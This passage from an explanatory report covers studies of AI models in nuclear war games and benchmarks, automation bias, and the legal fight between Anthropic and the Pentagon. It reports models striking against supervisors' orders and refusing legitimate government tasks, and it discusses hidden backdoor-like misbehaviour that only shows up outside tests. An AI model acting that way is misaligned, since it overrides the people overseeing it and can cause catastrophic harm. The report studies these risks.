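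That experiment had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same game to 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The players advised the American president during a fictional confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

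GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts on 13 of the 21 possible actions, and GPT-4 did not on 8. True agreement may be lower, because a comparison with only 21 human teams can miss fairly large differences. In the first move, the models tended to escalate more than the experts. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to let the weapon fire automatically. But both models also tended to choose holding fire unless fired upon, so they weren't simply more aggressive. The second move showed no clear pattern.

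The models were poor at imitating people. Their simulated teams discussed the crisis in what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This matters to anyone who wants a model to stand in for an enemy government. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a war game by NSI, an institute at George Mason University, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO attachés and senior officers. It had to produce a single Russian decision each turn, which gave the human players little chance to learn about disagreements in Moscow.

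### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

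| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games reaching the tactical nuclear level | Games reaching strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The wins do not include games in which a model played a copy of itself. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, with opponents backing down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

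Deadlines made the biggest difference to GPT-5.2. Without one, it typically escalated no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with one it typically went at least as far as threatening cities. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then, close to the deadline, ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited". Payne concludes that a model can look safe in one setting and behave very differently in another.

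That conclusion is sound, but the deadline may not be the cause. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, and some strongly encouraged nuclear war. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that then launched its missiles may only have been following its briefing.

The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game at once, so a country could win with a nuclear strike and never face retaliation. An accident rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three rungs up the ladder, and no chance of moving down. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had picked a lower rung and the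 accident rule raised it to all-out war, which the LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes.

Still, the rules can't explain all of the results, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns under them without going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Newspapers mostly repeated one figure, that 95 percent of the games saw tactical nuclear use. It also appears in King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). But Payne's category covers every action from a tactical strike upwards, including two that are only threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower.

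The LessWrong post points out that even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or a more severe action at most 11 percent of the time. Both figures can be right, because an average game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 10 percent chance of being such an action, about 96 percent of games would include at least one.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

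In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for advice without telling them to win. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about building, spreading or limiting nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country needed advice and adding sentences to raise the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

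In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Recommendations of nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

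Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 64 percent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The figures differ partly because the first counts whole games and the second counts single answers. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's design, in which models had to beat an opponent over many turns.

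The benchmark's most worrying result is that models were often inconsistent. When the researchers repeated an escalation question with the options in a different order, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and get very different advice. A consistent model isn't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

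On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this difference may be realistic, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests the effect of language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, it found that some models recommend far fewer strikes when they reason in Japanese than in English.

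A multiple-choice question leaves out much of what a real adviser would suggest, such as talking to allies or asking for more information. The researchers therefore offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up test. The models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

Scale AI develops decision systems for the US military, according to Rivera and colleagues, so it has a commercial interest here. It would presumably like the models to look dependable, and these results don't help them look that way.

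### Whether users can calm a model down

The main counter-evidence comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera and colleagues' calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested changes that any user could make. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They also added short instructions, each under 50 words, to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

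| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also cut nuclear attacks to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature, because earlier studies used the models carelessly. They expected a poorly trained model to be the hardest to control, so they reasoned that larger models should respond to such instructions at least as well.

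This is good evidence that much of the escalation in the earlier games was avoidable, but weaker evidence that the models are safe to consult. Escalation scores still rose during the game under every change, though less steeply. The researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always surrendered would have scored very well. And if 50 words can make a model escalate less, other words can probably make it escalate more, as the added sentences in the benchmark did, and an officer who believes an attack is coming is unlikely to write a calm prompt.

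### How people treat a machine's advice

Bad advice from an AI does little harm if people catch it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people relying on it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses case studies of Tesla cars, airliners and air defence to warn that this over-reliance, called automation bias, can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice from a machine.

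*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people trust AI too much or too little in matters of national security. About 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with help from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the helper as highly competent.

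The result resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough, with trust highest in the middle, but Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge of AI rather than a person's position in a programme. They also couldn't assign that knowledge at random, and people who study AI closely may have been careful to begin with.

Soldiers may behave differently from the public. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Researchers built a replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets, then ran two experiments on how it affected decisions. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the AI's advice reduced their aversion.

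This is somewhat reassuring for people who trust human oversight, since the participants were most reluctant where a mistake would do the most harm. But reluctance doesn't always lead to good decisions. If the machine correctly warns that a building is full of civilians, ignoring the warning could kill them. Explanations help only if they make people better at telling good advice from bad, because a persuasive argument for the wrong target is worse than no explanation. To test this, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations and count how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The Israeli result also doesn't contradict what happened with the Patriot batteries in 2003, because their operators had almost no time to think.

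Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that a study of American cadets suggests training could reduce automation bias, though he thinks the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". In an article on nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) expects the bias to become less likely as people gain experience with AI. He thinks a nuclear state's confidence that it could still strike back after an attack matters more. A state without that confidence is more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

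### What critics and proponents make of the results

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, treat the games of Rivera and colleagues as a reason for new kinds of arms control. Elbaum and Panter think the same games show a problem that users can manage. Panda and Reddie, who both study war games, say in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026) that Payne's work is more careful than the headlines about it. They argue that we can learn about models from games between models, but not about how human leaders behave in a crisis.

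They also argue that models might escalate because the published record they learn from is distorted. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve but little about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them, and discuss their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible but not reassuring, because a model that advises a general will have learned from much the same record.

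#### Does a game predict conduct?

Small changes in an experiment's design can reverse its result. In an earlier study that Elbaum and Panter describe, Jensen and other colleagues found that models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. In the new benchmark, the models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States. Neither result is strong evidence of what a model would advise in a real headquarters.

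*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, compares the models' moves with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a useful check on realism, but the models may have been trained on accounts of those disputes. In a better test, an armed force would run its own system during exercises and real incidents and keep the advice sealed until afterwards. Researchers could then compare it with the system's advice in simulations of the same events. To find out whether the advice changes decisions, they could randomly assign staffs to work with or without the system and compare their final decisions.

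#### Perfection or a tired human staff

Rivera and colleagues say that even rare unpredictable escalation is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. A supporter of military AI can answer that the alternative is a tired human staff, and people make terrible mistakes too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. If a staff gets 4 percent of its decisions badly wrong and a model only 2 percent, insisting on a perfect model would lead to more deaths.

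Models should be compared with a human staff, and so far the comparison doesn't favour the models. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study were less ready to escalate in the first move, and Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody can say whether recommending nuclear options 23 percent of the time is high. As Payne points out, every crisis we can study ended without nuclear use, so human restraint may be weaker than the absence of nuclear war since 1945 suggests.

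None of these researchers tested tired people. To settle the point, someone would have to give the same scenarios to rested officers and to officers coming off a night shift, both with and without a model's help, and to the model alone. Judges who didn't know the source of each decision would then score it, counting failures to act as well as rash attacks as errors.

A model could be more dangerous than human staffs even with the same error rate, because if it were installed in every headquarters it could make the same mistake everywhere on the same day, while different staffs tend to make different mistakes. Parnas's critics faced the same problem with battle groups that shared a program.

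#### The average or the rare extreme

Elbaum and Panter emphasise average scores, which show what a model usually recommends. For nuclear weapons, rare recommendations matter more. A model that recommends nuclear use in 2 percent of consultations, independently each time, will probably do so at least once in 35. That is harmless if somebody always rejects the recommendation, so the experiments on people matter as much as the games.

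The clean records in these studies also cover few games. GPT-4 launched no nuclear attack in 30 games, but if the three scenarios were equally risky, that is compatible with a chance of almost 10 percent per game. The ten clean runs with the de-escalation instruction are compatible with a chance of 26 percent per run. By the 3/n rule, showing that the chance is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 games without a nuclear attack. The benchmark's 380,000 answers suggest that a test of this size is feasible. Researchers should also search for the prompts that produce the worst advice, because an ordinary sample may never include them.

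#### Whether old models tell us about new ones

The models that Rivera and Lamparth tested date from 2023, and Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones he tested soon. People who play down the danger can point out that GPT-4 escalated far less than GPT-3.5. But Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders and better reasoning did not reduce the danger.

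These studies can't show a trend because each team used different rules as well as different models. Running the same scenarios on every new model would show one. Anyone can now do this with the scenarios that Jensen and colleagues have published, but developers may end up training future models on them, so testers will also need a second set that they keep secret.

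## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Two years later, the company and the department were in dispute over what Claude was fit to do. Anthropic said its own product was too unreliable to run weapons without people, and the department replied that suppliers don't get to decide that.

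### Two limits in the contract

The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), for which she reviewed both sides' emails, memos and declarations. Anthropic supplied the military with Claude Gov, a special version of its model, through other contractors. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

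Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce these terms.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From December, Amodei and Michael, the department's chief technology officer, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the department ran its operations. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials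 to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the department did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

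Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions but wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### From refusal to blacklist

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had six months to stop. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

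Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its copy of the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." CGTN (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this label, which falls under laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

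Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The case under a 2010 law went to Lin in San Francisco. The other law, from 2018, lets an excluded company go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

On 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

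### Judge Lin finds retaliation

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that officials should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before they acted. The department remained free to stop buying Claude.

The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term isn't acting covertly. She also found that the department had broken its own procedures, which called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

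The department originally feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Michael had written this and repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March, but he left it out of his next declaration a week later. Anthropic gave evidence, which the department didn't rebut, that a deployed model does not change and that the company can't access it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

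By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version of Claude. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings people can't fully inspect. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted the company, partly because of what Anthropic had told the press.

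### The D.C. Circuit upholds the label

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes it at length. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

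In response to the point that Anthropic could not reach a deployed model, the judges said that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using old versions that remain "trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that they also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted. Lin had described one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The case shows that unwanted refusals happen, but it is weak evidence about the version the military used.

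Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
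| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does open insistence on contract limits count? | No | Yes, if the supplier can restrict what the product does |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Officials had to give it before acting | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Left the designation in force |

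Both results can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) itself told the D.C. Circuit. The majority there had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The military and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's systems, but Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use it and lets contractors do unrelated business with Anthropic.

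The wording of the two laws doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, but part of the reason may be that they reviewed different actions. Lin also considered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which extended Anthropic's punishment far beyond military systems, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. But both designations relied on Michael's assessment, and the judges drew opposite conclusions about why the department acted.

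On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request.

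### What each side says about reliability

Anthropic based its objection to autonomous weapons on how Claude performed in training and testing. It argued that language models make mistakes, that they make more when unsupervised, and that a mistake with a weapon can kill people. Parnas had made a similar argument from inside the missile defence programme, but he thought nobody could ever trust that software. Anthropic limited its argument to today's models and wanted to keep selling them for other military work.

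The department's argument was mostly about authority. Lin records no official claiming that Claude could safely choose targets by itself. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The conservative America First Policy Institute was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in that court. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

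The builder of a model is better placed to measure how often it fails in tests, while a commander is better placed to judge the consequences of a failure and what would happen without the model. If a model identifies targets correctly 99.9 percent of the time and an army relies on it 10,000 times, it will pick about ten wrong targets. A commander defending a ship from missiles over open sea might accept that error rate, but it could be intolerable in a crowded city.

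The department's strongest argument concerns emergencies. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. A commander with a missile approaching can't wait for a company's permission. But Anthropic could not have stopped the commander from going ahead without it. Doing so would have broken a contract, and the company could have sued or refused to supply the next model.

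Judges have also worried that Claude itself might refuse orders. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. This is a reliability problem that could occur without any interference from Anthropic. A model trained to avoid harm may refuse a legitimate order because it resembles a forbidden one. The department can check for such refusals by testing Claude on its planned tasks, but finding rare ones would take thousands of tests.

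### A reliable system and a trusted supplier

The two sides often used "trust" and "reliability" to mean different things. A system is technically reliable if it works correctly often enough in the conditions where people will use it, which engineers can estimate from realistic tests. Trust in a supplier is a judgement about what the people who control the system will do, such as whether they will withdraw it or change it without saying so. People can judge this from the supplier's past conduct, contracts and access to the system.

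A system can pass one test and fail the other. An army could own every copy of a targeting program and employ the people who built it, and the program could still mistake buses for tanks. Another army could buy a program that never makes this mistake, only for the company that sold it to stop supporting it halfway through a war.

The remedies differ too. To protect itself against a difficult supplier, the department can keep working copies of the model, write better contracts and have a second supplier ready. None of these steps makes a model better at recognising a target. Replacing Anthropic with a company that accepts all lawful uses solves the department's problem with its supplier, but it does not address Anthropic's warning about reliability unless the new model is more reliable.

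If a supplier secretly trained a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances, ordinary tests might miss it. Such tampering is even harder to detect if the model can distinguish tests from real use. But this risk applies to every company that trains large models, and apart from its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has given no reason to think the company is more likely to tamper with a model than its rivals are.

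The argument also undermines the case for autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". If nobody can predict a model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, that is a good reason not to let it choose targets alone, and Anthropic had said much the same about its own product.

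### Other suppliers and retired officers

Hegseth told Amodei that none of the department's other suppliers had raised these concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the agreement's reported safety measures "safety theater". His company is OpenAI's main rival and had just lost a customer to it, so his opinion needs checking against the agreement.

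The other suppliers' silence is only weak evidence that their models are ready for autonomous weapons. A company that wants the contract has a reason not to mention any doubts, and after February it also knew the possible consequences of raising them.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. They had a direct interest, since their members sell to the government and could face similar actions.

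Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Their support makes it hard to present the case as a dispute between the military and software engineers. It doesn't show what serving officers think, since few would oppose their own secretary in court. Supporters of Anthropic in this case also don't have to share its view of autonomous weapons. Someone could think the department should have Claude for any lawful use and still consider the blacklist illegal.

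### Conscience, brand, politics and control

In his assessment, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. The company did stand to gain from refusing publicly, since it markets itself as the careful AI company and was preparing a share offering. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already blocking the penalties by then.

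The record suggests that Anthropic acted from conscience more than from a wish to promote its brand. Amodei gave Michael the same reasons in private emails that he later gave publicly, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also refused after Hegseth had told him what the penalty would be. Anthropic later estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It had reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, but even a much smaller sum would be a lot to give up for publicity.

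Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Its main argument against mass surveillance was that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible, a problem that a more accurate model would make worse. Hegseth was therefore right that Anthropic wanted its ethics, as well as its test results, to limit what the military could do.

The evidence that the government feared sabotage is weak. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April, White House officials were discussing how the government could use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. A government that feared sabotage would also worry about the code Claude wrote. Yet its lawyers conceded that the designation in Lin's case wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude to write software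 for national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

A fight over control explains the department's conduct much better. In a Fox News report carried by WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement or mass surveillance of Americans. If so, it was fighting for the right to decide this itself. A government can reasonably want that right, and the department could have secured it by refusing to renew the contract.

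The department's reasons for going further are harder to establish. Trump called Anthropic a radical left company, and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Lin treated such words as direct evidence of a wish to punish criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought the refused contract term was enough to explain the exclusion. Lin's explanation is more convincing for the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, because neither made military systems more dependable.

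People may suspect the judges of political motives too, because Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, also a Republican appointee, called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Whitford (2026).

### The rules on human control

The phrase "all lawful uses" matters so much because there is little law on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

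This doesn't mean a person has to approve each attack. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. It exempts some defences of crewed bases and ships against sudden attack, where people may have too little time to approve every shot. The directive is department policy rather than an act of Congress, so a defense secretary can change it. The ban on autonomous warfare in Anthropic's contract would have survived such a change.

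International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

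Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen the same month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader than Bessent's version but no more precise.

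"Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence and decides, or that he has a minute to object before a machine fires. The Patriot operators who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 were involved in the decision to fire, but they acted on the computer's error.
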